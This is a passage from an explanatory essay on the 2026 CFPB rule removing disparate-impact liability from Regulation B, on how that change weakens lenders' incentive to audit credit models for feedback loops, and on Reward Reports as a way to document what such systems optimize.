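For decades, US credit law gave lenders a reason to check their models for unequal effects every year, though it has never required them to. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. From 1977, the regulation recognized an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend itself by arguing that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice would have met that need equally well.

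The five-loan lender shut out a good group through bad luck. Members of that group could have argued that an uncertainty bonus would have served the lender's business at least as well while excluding fewer good borrowers. They would still have had to prove the disparity, but a careful lender had a reason to look for such alternatives before anyone sued.

A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the effects test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by deliberately using a neutral factor such as a zip code as a stand-in for race.

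The CFPB mainly argues that the statute doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. It also argues that making the regulation match the statute matters more than people's reliance on the old interpretation. The change also follows a 2025 executive order that directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that regulators from both parties accepted disparate impact claims for about 50 years, and that Congress amended the statute several times without ending them. Congress also modeled the statute on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact, and in 2015 the Court accepted it for housing too. This history is strong evidence of how people understood the statute,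 but a court that looks only at the wording could still side with the CFPB.

The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to strike down the rule. It argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that the CFPB's acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. In its suit, the alliance did not ask the court to block the rule while the case was pending.

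Regulation B used to forbid "acts or practices" that would discourage people, on grounds such as race, from applying. It now covers only statements, so a lender's choice of where to advertise or open branches no longer counts as discouragement by itself. A group could gradually disappear from the applicant pool even if the lender never made an illegal statement.

For-profit lenders also may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. These programs would have been one legal way to learn about a group by lending to it. A lender can still lend to people with short credit histories to learn about them, whatever their race or sex.

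### What is left of the incentive to look

Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages and other home loans under the federal Fair Housing Act. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, borrowers may have to rely on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may be unlawful there, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in 2026. A national lender would find it awkward to test its model only for New York borrowers.

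The incentive has therefore weakened most for non-mortgage loans in states without their own effects test. Harm from a feedback loop is usually unintended, so lenders making these loans now have little legal reason to look for it. Looking could even seem risky, because if a lender found that its model was shutting out a group and kept using it, a plaintiff might present that knowledge as evidence of intent.

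This reasoning is shortsighted if a court restores the old interpretation, because the lender might then face claims over a problem it could have fixed cheaply. Lenders still have a commercial reason to find applicants they wrongly refuse, but they usually have none to track approved borrowers whose scores fall.

Under either version of the regulation, lenders generally may not ask applicants for non-mortgage loans about their race or sex, so they have to guess each person's group. They also only have to keep most consumer applications for 25 months, which may be too short to see a slow feedback loop develop.

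### Reward Reports

None of these laws requires a developer to publish what its agent is designed to maximize, or how that objective has changed. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report. It is meant for reinforcement-learning systems and for ordinary models that developers repeatedly retrain.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) sets out six sections for a Reward Report: basic details, the system's goal, the people and institutions it affects, its technical design, its test results and plans for maintenance. The developer lists the measures included in the reward separately from those it only monitors, such as differences between groups, and explains why it left those out of the reward. It also records which effects on the outside world the system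 does and does not account for.

A lender might report that its system uses profit over 12 months as the reward, retrains monthly on approved loans, and does not account for what happens to refused applicants. An auditor could see from this that the system has a selective labels problem before looking at any data.

In the maintenance section, the developer sets a regular schedule for updating the report and lists events that require an earlier update, such as a fairness measure crossing a threshold or a request from a group with the right to demand an audit. The lender could include an alarm from a sequential test among these events. A changelog records each update, the reason for it and what the developer learned. If New York had required something similar, a new audit could not simply have replaced the old one.

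Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for a Meta chatbot called BlenderBot 3, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. BlenderBot's designers helped with its report. The reports show that the format can describe very different systems, but none of the four systems decides who gets a loan, a job or a visit from the police. The reports are also the researchers' own demonstrations, which are weaker evidence than a company keeping its report up to date for years.

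A Reward Report is voluntary and doesn't measure anything by itself. A lender could update its report on time and never find out what happened to the people it refused. The report would be more useful as part of a legal duty such as the EU's monitoring plan, because a regulator could then ask why a scheduled update was missing or why the lender had changed its system's reward.
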